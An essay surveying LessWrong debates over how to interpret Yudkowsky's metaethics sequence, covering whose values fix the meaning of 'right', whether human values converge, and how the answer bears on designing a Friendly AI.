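None of this would matter if everyone's values came to agree after enough learning and thought, because cases like that of Tom and Ines would not arise and both readings would give the same verdicts.

### Bob and Sally

Richard Chappell had put his abortion example to Yudkowsky in August 2008, with Sally instead of Jane as Bob's opponent. If Bob's claim is true whenever his own norms prohibit abortion, as they do, what is Sally denying?

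Yudkowsky replied that nobody can assume Bob's norms prohibit abortion. By Bob's morality he meant something like a short program with an enormous output that Bob has never seen, rather than a list of Bob's opinions. He compared it to a Turing machine (a very simple model of a computer) that has six states but writes about 4.6 × 10^1439 ones before it stops. Bob could get the output wrong because he has false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of, or because he settled on a definition of a person while he was confused about consciousness. A Christian upbringing that he has since rejected might also bias his judgement without his noticing.

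So Bob can be mistaken about his own morality. But Chappell replied that he had only meant to set that possibility aside for the sake of the example, which still needs an answer if Bob is not mistaken.

In a dialogue Yudkowsky imagined, Bob and Sally each think that most humans would come to agree with them after hearing the same facts and arguments. They therefore assume they are asking the same question until something proves otherwise, and they would do so even if their moralities matched only "up to the third decimal place". Bob then admits that they might differ in a way nothing could resolve, as a human differs from a paperclip maximiser. In that case, he says, "We would agree that we have a disagreement, but we would both be wrong", because they would not mean the same thing by "right".

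This is the clearest statement in the posts, and it puts Tom and Ines in the first row of the table. Yudkowsky seems to have held that each speaker's "right" refers to that speaker's own standard, and that people may normally assume their standards match. He wanted them to be very slow to give up that assumption, and to save "we are only different optimization processes" for paperclip maximisers rather than say it of humans whose arguments they dislike. He thought even a psychopath shares a moral frame with other people if, fully informed, the psychopath would take a pill to stop being one.

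One commenter thought it far more extreme to say that not one of 6.5 billion humans is a stable psychopath. Another replied that none of them is a unicorn either. Yudkowsky hadn't quite said that there were no stable psychopaths, since he allowed that some psychopaths might refuse the pill. A commenter, Virge, asked how sure he was that most moral disagreements come from missing information, poor reasoning or defects. Virge also asked whether he would tell a homosexual that a fully informed person would take a pill to change. Yudkowsky said he would take a pill to repair a damaged ability to care about others because he valued humanity and wanted to stay with it. That is a good reason for someone who already has that wish, but not for a contented psychopath.

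### Which side was he on?

In a LessWrong thread for stupid questions, a reader who had been through the sequence twice asked for a summary. Someone offered Chappell's, in which the speaker's desires explain what "right" refers to. Another commenter was amazed that people took this for Yudkowsky's view, since it looked like egoism with moral preferences counted among a person's own values. The commenter was that kind of egoist and had always assumed Yudkowsky wasn't.

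The egoist commenter thought morality was a matter of taste, like root beer, which some people find delicious and others disgusting. Yudkowsky seemed to want one algorithm for everybody. His slogan "shut up and multiply", for instance, implied that each person's welfare counts the same. The commenter therefore thought Yudkowsky agreed with Chappell. But Chappell wanted a more objective morality than he thought Yudkowsky offered, and his summary made Yudkowsky's position sound like the commenter's.

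Someone answered that the egoist had confused what "right" means with what people should do. A philanthropist might value joy and freedom for everyone. By "right" she would then mean everyone's joy and freedom, and she could consistently say that people should promote them whether they want to or not. This answer removes the supposed conflict with "shut up and multiply", but leaves open whether anyone else means the same thing by "right".

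Two other people in the thread disagreed about this. One said that "good" meant slightly different things in his language and Yudkowsky's, just as he seemed to use "blonde" differently from almost everyone he knew. The other quoted a formulation by a commenter called steven, which Yudkowsky had accepted in 2008. On steven's account, when Ines tells Tom what he should do, she is talking about a problem defined by the mental machinery that she and Tom share, or at least that she claims they share.

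This is a third reading, because the standard belongs to the people in the conversation, not to one speaker or the whole species. It fits Bob and Sally's dialogue fairly well. It also explains why readers could find both "me" and "us" in the posts, since a speaker who assumes that others share the same standard has little reason to distinguish the two.

### Komponisto's four formulas

In ChrisHallquist's 2013 thread, komponisto tried to separate what Yudkowsky had argued for from what he had assumed. He used the abbreviation CEV for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together, to the extent that their wishes would agree.

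1. *morality[humans] = CEV[humans]*. Human morality is whatever humanity's extrapolated values favour.
2. *For all X, morality[X] = CEV[X]*. The same rule holds for every kind of mind, so Pebblesorter morality is whatever the Pebblesorters' extrapolated values favour.
3. *If (1), then for all X, morality[X] = CEV[humans]*. If human values settle human morality, they settle everybody else's too.
4. *If (1), then morality[humans] = CEV["humans"]*. The quotation marks stand for whatever humans happen to be like at the time. If somebody gave all humans new values tomorrow, this would change what people mean by "morality" today.

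Komponisto complained that Yudkowsky argues for the first formula, which is an ethical theory, but never for the second, which is the metaethical one. Instead, Yudkowsky spends much of his effort attacking claims like the third and fourth, which komponisto thought were irrelevant.

Douglas_Knight thought the job of metaethics was to point to an ethical theory, with ethics beginning once people have agreed on one, and he asked what else anyone would do in metaethics. Komponisto replied that people argue about which theory is correct in ethics, while metaethics asks what it would mean for a theory to be correct and how anyone could know. Knight said that Yudkowsky's claims were all metaethical but pinned down an ethical theory. Komponisto answered that a series should be named after its conclusion, and that if he himself derived a theory of physics from art history, he would call the result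 his physics sequence.

Much of this dispute is about a title, and Knight has the stronger case there. The first formula is an account of what makes acts right, without specifying which acts are right, and most philosophers would call that metaethics. Komponisto has a stronger case about the missing argument. Yudkowsky would never have written the second formula, because he denies that Pebblesorters have a morality at all. But the idea behind it, that whatever standard guides a mind comes from that mind's own values after reflection, can be stated without the word "morality". Yudkowsky relies on this idea whenever he contrasts "right" with "p-right", and he illustrates it much more than he argues for it.

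The formulas also don't specify whether X must be a species or can be a single person. If X must be a species, Tom and Ines share one morality. If X can be a single person, the second formula gives each of them a separate morality, and the first formula has no single human morality to describe unless people's extrapolated values agree.

### Would human values converge?

Komponisto was replying to Luke Muehlhauser, who had written that the sequence still confused him. Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had shown that something like moral realism is possible in a purely physical universe. Yudkowsky also seemed to say that it is true in ours, but Muehlhauser couldn't find the argument for that. It might be true if people's values strongly converged once they had better information and enough time to work out their contradictions, but as far as he could see, nobody had argued that they would.

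Hallquist asked whether Muehlhauser meant convergence among all agents, which Yudkowsky would reject, or only among psychologically normal humans. For convergence among humans, he pointed to the evolutionary argument in Yudkowsky's post on the psychological unity of humankind. A complex organ depends on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction shuffles the genes in every generation. If some piece of mental machinery needed ten genes, and half the population had each of them, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. So evolution can build complex machinery only out of genes that nearly everyone already has, and all humans should have much the same machinery.

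This is a good reason to expect people to share a capacity for moral thought, but a weaker reason to expect them to reach the same conclusions. Similarly, nearly all children are born able to learn a language, but they grow up speaking different ones.

Muehlhauser said he had deliberately left open how widely Yudkowsky meant the claim to apply. He pointed to several philosophers who doubt that values would converge, and to one exception, Michael Smith. Ishaan objected that some of them show only that rational agents need not converge, which doesn't settle whether humans would. He thought humans probably wouldn't converge completely either, but that their values might still be spread around a single peak. Vaniver asked in the same thread whether human values form a narrow enough cluster. The answer surely depends on what people want to use the cluster for. A loose one may be enough to condemn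 murder without resolving the case of Tom and Ines.

Ishaan had earlier taken Yudkowsky to be assuming that if people from a culture that practised torture and human sacrifice received modern knowledge and comforts, their morality would slowly come to resemble ours, and not the reverse. He called this an empirical question. Moss_Piglet thought psychopaths, perhaps 1% of the population, already counted against the assumption, since psychopathy might be a stable evolutionary strategy and not a malfunction. Viliam_Bur suspected that psychopaths' values are mostly a subset of everyone else's, with empathy among the missing parts. Ishaan saw no reason to limit the objection to psychopaths, because plenty of neurologically ordinary people, including Tom, strongly want justice to include revenge.

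The man who used "blonde" in his own way gave two more examples. He thought getting angry was usually blameworthy, while many of his friends blamed people who failed to get angry at outrages, and he couldn't trace the difference to anything deeper. He also mentioned the repugnant conclusion, the claim that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller, much happier one. By his account, Peter Singer and Robin Hanson accept it, while Derek Parfit treats it as a reason to reject the theory behind it. He doubted that more information would make them agree. His opponent replied that everyone can see why people admire both a merciful person and a courageous one, so the first man and his friends were only weighing the same intuitions differently. Even if so, people who weigh the same intuitions differently can reach opposite verdicts, and reflection need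 not make their weights equal.

Muehlhauser was right that the posts contain no real argument for convergence, since Yudkowsky only expressed a hope for it. On the individual reading, he needs convergence for Tom and Ines to be talking about the same thing, but not for their moral claims to be true, because each claim can be true by the speaker's own standard.

### What if there is nothing to name?

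Even one person's values might not settle under reflection. In a comment on *The Meaning of Right*, Marcello wrote that he was "by no means persuaded that the extrapolation would be coherent at all". Evolution left humans with an untidy heap of desires, and he saw no reason to expect them to behave like arithmetic. Which arguments a person came to trust could depend on the order they heard them in, their mood or a recent cup of coffee. He asked what would happen if a person's reflection could settle on several different sets of values, or never settle.

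In a 2011 comment on a post by Muehlhauser about metaethics and AI, Wei Dai objected that if a person's extrapolated values aren't coherent, Yudkowsky's "right" doesn't refer to anything. Wei Dai argued that the word should still mean something in that case, because he could tell by introspection that he meant something by "it's right for me to save that child." He had no satisfactory theory of his own, but he thought the correct one had to do at least as well as equating "right" with his current preferences, and that a theory on which "right" means nothing did worse.

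TheOtherDave replied that a religious believer can sincerely say that God has commanded him to save a child, but his sincerity doesn't show that "God" refers to anything. The same goes for "right". This seems correct, and it means Wei Dai's argument can't rest on introspection.

Another commenter, apparently Vladimir_Nesov, asked how anyone could be so confident when neither "extrapolated" nor "coherent" had a precise meaning. He treated coherence as a rule of thumb for improving a mind. If a person's values grew incoherently, either this was a mistake the person could correct or there was nothing wrong with it. Wei Dai thought this was Nesov's own theory, not Yudkowsky's, though he accepted that Yudkowsky's general approach might survive with better definitions.

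The objection is strongest if the extrapolation doesn't cohere at all. Yudkowsky tied "right" to the extrapolation only so far as it is coherent, so it can partly succeed. Someone's values might never reach a stable view of punishment but still firmly favor dragging a child off the tracks. "Right" would then apply to the rescue and have gaps elsewhere. The gaps would probably be larger on the shared reading, because Tom and Ines can each be fully coherent and still disagree.

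In *Another Argument Against Eliezer's Meta-Ethics* (5 February 2011), Wei Dai made a different argument that didn't depend on extrapolation or coherence. He took Yudkowsky to mean by "right" a property of a computation that is essentially an idealised version of Yudkowsky. Dai argued that it would be strange if this idealised Yudkowsky didn't use the word "right" himself. If he means the same by it as the actual Yudkowsky, his reasoning is circular, because saving someone is right if he thinks it is. If he means something else, the actual Yudkowsky should conclude that his own theory of the word is wrong.

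ArisKatsaris thought the same reasoning would show that an ideal version of him couldn't know the height of Everest unless he already knew it. Wei Dai reasonably replied that the cases differ, because nobody's idealised opinion determines how high Everest is. Jimrandomh suggested that the ideal version only has to return a score for each action. If it thinks "this is moral" along the way, it just means "this is what I'm going to answer", which is harmless as long as the chain of such thoughts ends. Wei Dai called this perhaps the most promising solution, but he wondered what "right" would mean to the ideal version while it was still deciding whether to maximise people's total or average happiness.

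An ideal Yudkowsky who asks what he himself will conclude is reasoning in a circle, like the peculiar calculator that Yudkowsky used as an example of what morality is not like. On Yudkowsky's account, the ideal version would ask whether the child lived and whether anyone got hurt, not what its own verdict would be. Orthonormal replied along these lines that both versions of Yudkowsky use "right" to mean the output of a certain algorithm, and the ideal version merely happens to be that algorithm. Wei Dai agreed that a proper definition of "right" would avoid the circle, perhaps by picking out a logical structure without using the word "right" itself, but nobody in the thread supplied such a definition.

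## Did the readers who claimed to understand the posts agree?

Chris Hallquist asked in October 2013 why people hadn't understood the sequence, and put "(apparently?)" in his title because the posts had made perfect sense to him. He thought he might differ from the average reader in two ways. He had a background in academic philosophy, and had connected the posts with rigid designators independently of Richard Chappell. He had also read *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky's story about the baby-eating aliens, before starting the series. He was thinking of writing an explanation and wanted to know which points gave people trouble.

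### A poll and a better question

Someone in ChrisHallquist's thread polled readers on whether they had understood the sequence when they read it. The result surprised Hallquist, presumably because many more readers answered yes than he expected. He wondered whether the complaints had come from a "loud minority", or whether the poll had for some reason attracted people who understood.

Moss_Piglet suggested another explanation, that many people who misunderstand something don't know that they do. It's also possible to understand something and think you don't. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in the same thread that he was still confused, but Ishaan replied that Muehlhauser had understood exactly what Yudkowsky meant and had found a real problem with it.

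Shmi asked, "How do you know if you understood it?" and whether there was a set of problems that would test a reader's understanding. Vaniver liked the idea, but nobody in the thread wrote any problems. TheAncientGeek thought the decisive test was being able to explain the theory, and reported that several people had tried to explain it to him and given up in confusion. That test also depends on the listener, so a failed explanation doesn't necessarily mean that the explainer misunderstood the theory.

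### Four problems

A reader who understands the theory ought to be able to say what it implies about cases like these:

- If somebody changed every human brain overnight, would different things be right?
- Do humans and Pebblesorters disagree about what is right?
- Do two humans disagree if their values would still differ after all the learning and reflection they could do?
- If people's values never settle into anything coherent, does "right" refer to nothing?

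Yudkowsky answers no to the first two questions. He gives the same answer to the third in his dialogue between Bob and Sally, where Bob says that he and Sally would both be wrong to think they disagreed. On the fourth, he wrote only that the extrapolation counts to the extent it is coherent.

The table gives the answers that six explanations of Yudkowsky's view imply. Jack and Rob Bensinger belong in it because neither thought he had trouble understanding the view itself. Jack said he was mostly confused about why everyone insisted on calling it realism, and Bensinger didn't see where the confusion was.

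| Explanation | Would new brains change what is right? | Do humans and Pebblesorters disagree? | Do two humans with different extrapolated values disagree? | Is "right" empty if values are incoherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chappell | No | No, they mean different things | No, they mean different things | Not stated |
| Ishaan | Unclear | No | Yes, and there is a correct answer | Not stated |
| nshepperd | No | No | Not stated | Not stated |
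| Bensinger | Apparently yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Jack | Apparently yes, though people talk as if it were no | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but he assumes there isn't "too much contradiction" |
| LessWrong's wiki entry | Not stated | Not stated, though moral truths would not compel every mind | Not stated, though their subjects can overlap heavily | Not stated |

The explainers who address the Pebblesorters all give Yudkowsky's answer. There is less agreement about whether changing everyone's brains would change what is right. If ethics refers to preferences in particular brains, as Bensinger thought, then rewiring those brains should change the ethical facts. Nshepperd's cake example rules that out. Ishaan's wording allows either answer, because he wrote both that "good" is roughly equivalent to humanity's extrapolated values and that love and pleasure are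 part of its definition. Tyrrell_McAllister noticed this and pointed out that Yudkowsky wants the answer to be no.

Nshepperd illustrated the difference with the Pebblesorters. Someone told to sort pebbles into prime heaps would start by working out some prime numbers, but someone told to do whatever Pebblesorters care about would have to find a Pebblesorter and question it. Viliam_Bur replied that the human case is similar. Someone with a Friendly AI's source code could run it, but someone told to carry out humanity's extrapolated values would have to question some humans. One difference, he said, is that reading the AI's code would teach someone about humans, because humans care about humans, whereas studying prime numbers would teach them nothing about Pebblesorters.

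That difference may explain why so many people answer yes. If everyone woke up tomorrow hating music, giving your neighbour concert tickets would no longer be kind, even by a fixed standard that includes people's enjoyment. So on Yudkowsky's view, as on anyone's, some changes to brains change which acts are right. He denies only that the standard itself would change, and a reader thinking about tastes could easily miss this.

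Chappell and Ishaan interpreted Yudkowsky differently on moral disagreements between humans. On Chappell's reading, people whose values differ after reflection are talking past each other. Ishaan compared human moral arguments to the Pebblesorters' arguments about heaps, which have a correct answer. TheAncientGeek asked him whether he meant the extrapolated values of individual humans or of humanity, and complained that he had been ambiguous. Ishaan answered that he was ambiguous because he was describing Yudkowsky's usage, which was also ambiguous. Elsewhere in the thread he considered accepting the unwelcome conclusion that some humans end up with alien values that aren't good.

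Hallquist might have said that this case is rare, since he thought Yudkowsky expected psychologically normal humans to converge. TheAncientGeek asked him, as someone who apparently understood Yudkowsky, to settle whether the view was relativist. Hallquist doesn't seem to have replied.

### Who wrote the wiki entry?

The wiki's omission is interesting because Yudkowsky probably wrote most of the relevant paragraph. The page's revision history on LessWrong lists an edit in which he added 1,104 characters and removed 2,087, with the comment that the page "needs to plunge directly into the topic". Judging by the order and size of the edits, this one introduced the third-person description of his own philosophy. That description already called him a cognitivist but not a moral realist, and mentioned his worry that the sequence had failed to convey its central point.

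The label is apparently Yudkowsky's own, but an editor called Joao Fabiano seems to have later added the explanation that Yudkowsky therefore denies that moral sentences refer to facts about the world. That explanation fits badly with Yudkowsky's earlier defence of moral facts. Fabiano first wrote "moral statements" and then changed it to "moral sentences", which matches the nine characters added and ten removed in his second edit.

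Yudkowsky also seems to have written the sentence about human agreement, according to which people who use similar words like "morality" can be talking about "highly overlapping subject matter". This claim is weaker than Ishaan's reading that all humans are asking the same question. It is a little more hopeful than Chappell's reading, but it leaves open what happens where the subject matter doesn't overlap.

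### What became of the explanations?

People had been trying to explain the sequence for years by then. In Muehlhauser's 2011 thread, Yudkowsky endorsed ata's answers, but they didn't help Muehlhauser understand. Psy-Kosh offered a "super summarized summary", in which "morality" refers to a certain set of values, or to a way of judging states of affairs together with the ways people revise it. According to this summary, humans happen to care about morality and not about maximising paperclips, and it is better to be moral than "paperclipish", where "better" just means more moral.

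Psy-Kosh's summary gives the right answer about paperclip maximisers, and presumably would for Pebblesorters too. But it uses the phrase "we humans" throughout, so it doesn't help with two humans whose values differ. Vladimir_Nesov doubted that a summary would help at all. He may have been right about Muehlhauser, who could follow Chappell's summary but still didn't know whether Yudkowsky accepted it.

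Another short attempt came in reply to the reader who had read the sequence twice. That reader took the argument to be that our morality is what we evolved, that humans are all we have, and that our morality is therefore good and deserves to control the entire future. The reader admitted that this sounded silly when put that way. The reply said that morality is good because goals like joy and beauty are good, with qualifications in "Appendices A through OmegaOne". This corrects the reader's mistake because it doesn't use evolution to justify morality. But the reply is also a joke, and it leaves all the hard questions to the appendices.

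Muehlhauser planned a more ambitious series, called *No-Nonsense Metaethics*. In an early post, *What is Metaethics?*, he explained what he hoped to solve and began by separating what is right from what people think is right. LessWrong's entry describes his distinction between "austere" metaethics, which can work out the right action only once someone has defined "right", and "empathic" metaethics, which would first help a person discover what they mean by the word and clear up any contradictions in it.

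A reply to Muehlhauser, apparently from Yudkowsky, conceded "the partial failure of the metaethics sequence". The writer wasn't sure what to do about that, or about the sequence failing for Muehlhauser in particular, and sounded doubtful about Muehlhauser's "setting out to heroically resolve confusions". Muehlhauser didn't finish his own series. He wrote in 2013 that he had meant to explore the issues in a vocabulary he found clearer but still hadn't got around to it. Carinthium then asked readers to vote on whether finishing the series was the best use of Muehlhauser's time.

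Hallquist did publish one post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013), about a week after his original question. Byrnema had told him that of course there are universally compelling arguments in mathematics and science, which surprised him because he had taken Yudkowsky's denial to cover every subject. When he reread Yudkowsky's post, he found few concrete examples in it. Others were scattered through other posts, so he collected some.

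One of them is a mind that rejects *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A". In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise refuses to draw the conclusion, so Achilles adds a premise. The tortoise accepts the new premise but still refuses the conclusion, and the same would happen however many premises Achilles added.

Another is a mind that never learns. An urn contains ten balls, each red or white, and the mind is certain that a monkey chose each one independently, with a 1/4 chance of red. Even after drawing nine red balls, it gives the tenth a 1/4 chance of being red, because it assumes that the colour of one ball is no evidence about any other.

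Hallquist made the same point Yudkowsky had made with his barrel of balls. The age of the earth would be the same even if no evidence could ever persuade some young-earth creationists.

The first commenter under one copy of the post accepted all of this but thought it missed what worried people. A universally compelling argument could mean one that would persuade even a rock, and everyone can agree that there are none, or one that would persuade any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. Physics seems to have arguments of the second kind, but no argument would make a sane and intelligent paperclip maximiser value beauty or justice. Somebody objected, much as Eugine_Nier had to Ishaan, that this just defines sanity as being open to the right arguments. Tyrrell_McAllister proposed defining sanity as a tendency to form true beliefs from many kinds of evidence, which avoids the circularity fairly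 well. A paperclip maximiser could be sane by that definition, and could even know which acts are moral, without caring whether its own acts were.

Hallquist seems to have thought the objection had merit. In an added note, he wondered whether people bothered by the lack of universally compelling arguments were really bothered by the orthogonality thesis about intelligence and goals. His post clarified what Yudkowsky had said about arguments, but its intended readers probably had a different worry.

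The discussion under it did produce a good short summary of the theory. One commenter imagined that all humans had only ever spoken one language, which they called "the Language". When aliens arrive who speak another language, philosophers argue about whether the aliens have the Language. The answer depends on whether the word means one particular language or languages in general, and "morality" is ambiguous in the same way. Another commenter concluded that by "morality" Yudkowsky means "the token, not the type". Probably no one came closer in so few words to his view of aliens, but the summary doesn't settle how many humans share the same morality.

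Another attempt at explanation broke down because the two people wanted different things from it. Yudkowsky had argued that people who feel the same about saving 5,000 lives and 50,000 have not discovered a moral truth, because the brain fails to multiply. A reader asked for clarification of the metaethics, unable to see how this fitted with basing morality on what humans feel. A commenter answered that human intuitions include intuitions about how to settle conflicts between intuitions. The reader thought Yudkowsky had no justification for including those, and described an option that would have the best consequences but leave whoever chose it permanently guiltier and less happy. The commenter replied that this was now criticism rather than a request for clarification, and left the discussion.

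That seems a pity, because the example still contained a misreading. It counts only against the theory that people should do whatever will leave them feeling best, which wasn't Yudkowsky's view.

### Why were the posts hard to follow?

Timtyler thought the most likely explanation was that the sequence didn't make sense. He remembered much of it as long, rambling and esoteric, and as arguing from premises he didn't share. Hallquist agreed that it was long and rambling but said the same of the other sequences, including the one on quantum mechanics, and asked which premises timtyler meant. Length put some people off. In another thread, a critic of Yudkowsky's metaethics admitted skimming many of the essays and blamed their "excessive and obfuscating length". But the reader who thought the argument sounded silly had gone through the series twice, and Toby Ord responded to the posts as they came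 out.

Skipping the earlier posts explains some other cases. Manfred didn't understand the sequence the first time. He thought this was probably because he hadn't fully absorbed *A Human's Guide to Words*, Yudkowsky's earlier series on language, which the metaethics sequence heavily imitates. Hallquist's experience also fits, since he had already encountered the Babyeaters in fiction. LessWrong's list of the posts shows how much the argument depends on their order. *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, which introduces the distinction behind the pill example, comes long before the post that relies on it. But Muehlhauser noted in 2011 that Yudkowsky's original audience had already worked through his posts on language and quantum physics and still got lost.

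Nshepperd thought the posts confused readers because most people don't have a good grasp of the difference between sense and reference, and nobody explains it well. Larks, who had studied academic philosophy, found the posts much clearer after realising that they were basically about rigid designation. TsviBT had never heard of rigid designators but said that the sequence made perfect sense. Jack understood the posts perfectly well and still called the view subjectivism. Gjm, whose summary nshepperd had corrected, already understood the distinction between sense and reference. He blamed his misleading wording on typing comments on a tablet, which tempted him to keep them short.

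Philosophical training could also get in the way. Muehlhauser suspected that he found Yudkowsky's vocabulary confusing because he already knew the professional one. A commenter in his 2011 thread thought he was wrong to take a list of standard controversies and expect a standard response to each. Larks complained that it didn't help when Yudkowsky adopted the term "rigid designation" and misused it. Yudkowsky seemed to Larks to think it meant a magical connection between a sound and an object, so that the sound would refer to that object no matter who made it. The term actually concerns only a word as particular speakers use it.

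Of these explanations, vocabulary is therefore the most plausible for the trained readers, and missing background is the most plausible for some of the others. Either could explain why people gave different answers about changing everyone's brains, a question the posts answer clearly. Neither explains why Chappell and Ishaan, who both understood the theory well, disagreed over whether two humans with different values mean the same thing by "right".

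Buybuydandavis had a simpler explanation for that. He thought Yudkowsky had talked about an abstract algorithm without specifying whether it was one person's values, another's or some mixture, so readers imagined the answer for themselves. He guessed that this was deliberate, because clearing it up wouldn't have taken much effort, and he found it peculiar that people kept debating Yudkowsky's conclusions while Yudkowsky was "wandering about here somewhere". There is little evidence that it was deliberate, and the dialogue between Bob and Sally counts against it. But that dialogue is in a separate post. In the central post, *The Meaning of Right*, "my" standard and "our" standard appear side by side, so a reader could finish it quite sure of having understood it, whichever answer they had settled on.

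## Why did participants think the answer mattered?

Yudkowsky wanted to build a machine that would do what is right, so readers had a practical reason to care what he meant by "right". Vagueness that would only puzzle a philosopher's readers could lead a programmer to build the wrong machine.

Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2011 that Richard Chappell's summary had made the theory clear to him, but that Chappell's objections troubled him. Chappell had objected that the theory leaves too little room for moral error and gives too large a role to desire. This worried Muehlhauser especially if Yudkowsky was relying on the theory to design Friendly AI. He thought getting metaethics right was "an urgent problem" for a project that important, and he wasn't sure Yudkowsky had done it. He added that Yudkowsky might well be right for reasons Muehlhauser couldn't yet see, and that Muehlhauser had held his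 current view for less than two years.

A year later, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) discussed the proposal to make an AI want what people want before it improves itself beyond their control. But what people want is hard to specify. The paper recommended "ideal preference" theories of value as a promising approach. These theories hold that what is valuable is what people would want under better conditions, such as if they knew all the facts.

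Toby Ord's rejected summary of 2008 belongs to the same family, and in his simplest example it gave the same answer as Yudkowsky's own theory. If the designers of an AI only need to know what it should do, they might manage without settling what "should" means, provided they fix whose wants count and at what time. (The machine told to "do what I want" went wrong because its programmer hadn't.)

### Did it make any difference to the design?

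In ChrisHallquist's 2013 thread, the commenter cousin_it asked that any new explanation of the sequence begin with the effect metaethics might have on the design of a Friendly AI. Cousin_it thought people might otherwise be working on mere "confusions about words".

TheOtherDave replied that anyone building a machine to behave morally has some reason to understand the assumptions behind moral practice, just as anyone building a tunnelling machine has reason to understand tunnelling. But TheOtherDave wasn't sure that the work actually done, including the sequence, had served any purpose "other than rhetorical".

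V_V wanted to drop the moral vocabulary and treat AI safety as safety engineering, arguing that morality and friendliness are traits of human psychology and that people struggle to apply the words even to animals. TheOtherDave agreed that the words mislead people but thought "safety" was just as bad for a self-improving machine more intelligent than any human. That seems right. An engineer can make a boiler safe without a theory of value because everyone agrees that boilers shouldn't explode. Nobody has a list of the accidents to prevent in a machine that could rearrange the world, and anyone who tried to write one would soon be asking what people care about.

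Fubarobfusco raised a similar doubt about people, suggesting that someone who knew the true metaethical theory might not behave any better, or even have more accurate moral beliefs, if metaethics is like the metaphysics of mathematics. Douglas_Knight answered that philosophy has sometimes affected mathematics. A century ago it led some mathematicians to develop constructive mathematics, and Platonists still debate which axioms to add to set theory, while formalists think the matter ends once a question is shown to be undecidable. Carinthium said they had been a moral nihilist until reading Yudkowsky's posts. That shows the posts could change someone's metaethics, though Carinthium didn't claim that the posts make anyone less selfish.

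The sequence's clearest lessons for design are that a builder shouldn't expect a machine to discover morality unaided, or reward it for satisfying whatever desires people happen to have. Muehlhauser's restatement without moral words preserves the second lesson, which supports TheOtherDave's position. The unresolved question of whose values fix the meaning of "right" would matter more, but only to a builder who derives the machine's goal from the meaning of the word. A machine built around one person's values might act very differently from one built around humanity's. Another builder could choose humanity's values simply because that seems fairer.

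### Is morality like arithmetic?

Wei Dai's challenge of December 2012 was more fundamental, because it concerned the comparison with mathematics that Yudkowsky used to explain how moral claims can be true. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky discusses a Terry Pratchett scene in which Susan is told that people act as if the universe contained some rightness by which to judge it. He thinks she should have replied that the standard isn't in the universe. Similarly, if a table holds a heap of 2 apples and a heap of 3, nobody will find a 6 by grinding up the table, but the product of the two numbers is still 6.

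The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, quotes the next step in Yudkowsky's argument, that no physical change could make it right to slaughter babies. Yudkowsky considers a claim a logical truth if nobody can coherently picture a world where it is false, and he concludes that what is right is a logical matter.

Wei Dai replied a few days later with *Morality Isn’t Logical*. He wrote that a system of logic comes with a way to check proofs. If the system is consistent, someone who has checked a proof can accept its conclusion without worrying that another proof will contradict it. Moral arguments don't give that assurance, because people keep overturning them with other moral arguments.

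He later gave Yudkowsky's case for multiplying and another post, "Shut Up and Divide", as examples. Suppose a woman would give £100 to save a stranger. Multiplication implies that she should value a million strangers at £100 million. But suppose an appeal on behalf of a million strangers moves her to give only £1,000. Division implies that each stranger is worth a tenth of a penny to her. Both arguments start from something she feels and use correct arithmetic, but the arithmetic doesn't show which feeling to trust.

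Wei Dai worried that readers would credit morality with the consistency of mathematics because Yudkowsky called it logic. He wrote that, for all anyone knows, a person thinking about fairness is on a random walk from one conclusion to another, depending on which arguments turn up first and on the person's mood. He wasn't sure what Yudkowsky meant by calling morality logic. If the claim was only that moral thinking is an algorithm and that logic can be used to study it, he thought it was true, but equally true of literary criticism.

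The fullest reply came from RobbBB, apparently Rob Bensinger, who thought that by "logical" Yudkowsky meant little more than abstract and carefully specified. Fairness isn't located anywhere, and neither is difficulty or the legal system of Switzerland. RobbBB divided the view into three claims:

- People could give moral words precise meanings reasonably close to their ordinary ones, as a biologist might define "dog" by its genome.
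- Moral words with those meanings would not require any magical objects, only those of physics, logic and mathematics.
- It is useful to go on talking in moral terms, provided people use them in this precise way.

Another commenter pointed out that the philosophers Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and Frank Jackson accept much the same claims. Wei Dai had no immediate objection to the second and third claims if he granted the first. But he thought that making "morality" precise was unusually hard, and that the reasoning people use to do it is different from the kind they can use once they have a definition.

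Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, liked the division but wanted a slightly stronger claim, that logical talk uses axioms to narrow down the possible mathematical models. His own moral arguments appealed to "implicit and hopefully shared reasons-for-action", not to axioms. He claimed that those reasons have a description, and that any idealised version of them would too, but he didn't claim to have written down a usable one.

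Wei Dai asked whether this meant anything more than that moral thinking is an algorithm, a claim too weak to distinguish morality from anything else. The alternative, that the reasons are unknown axioms forming a consistent system, seemed too strong given what was known. He also complained that Yudkowsky had named several parts (moral arguments, reasons for action, descriptions of those reasons, a utility function) without saying how they fit together. In decision theory, he said, even the unfinished parts have specified types of input and output. Nobody in the thread seems to have answered him, which is the best evidence there that an unclear theory of "right" also left the specification unclear.

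RobbBB had a good answer to the argument from disagreement. The Pythagoreans reasoned carelessly about numbers and quarrelled over whether irrational ones exist, but somebody like Euclid could still reason about numbers carefully. Wei Dai replied that he had claimed only that nobody knows how to do careful moral reasoning yet and that it might turn out to be impossible. People working on decision theory can at least expect the right answer to be fairly simple, which guides their search, whereas human values are probably complex. He suggested that the question of which mathematical sets really exist might be an example of a subject that nobody can reason about carefully.

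Another commenter compared morality to a number on a note inside a closed box. It can be accurate to say that the box contains a number even if nobody can find out which one. Likewise, people can know what kind of thing morality is without being able to identify the right morality for an AI. This defends Yudkowsky's comparison about as well as anyone in the thread did, but an AI's designers would still need to know the number.

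Pigliucci mostly sided with Yudkowsky. He pointed out that logic also includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where nobody expects mathematical proof, and that evolution is still a fact even though people deny it. But he rejected Yudkowsky's claim that moral judgement is logic "all the way down". He thought Yudkowsky had simply assumed that life and consciousness are better than paperclips, and that only the biology of social animals could justify this.

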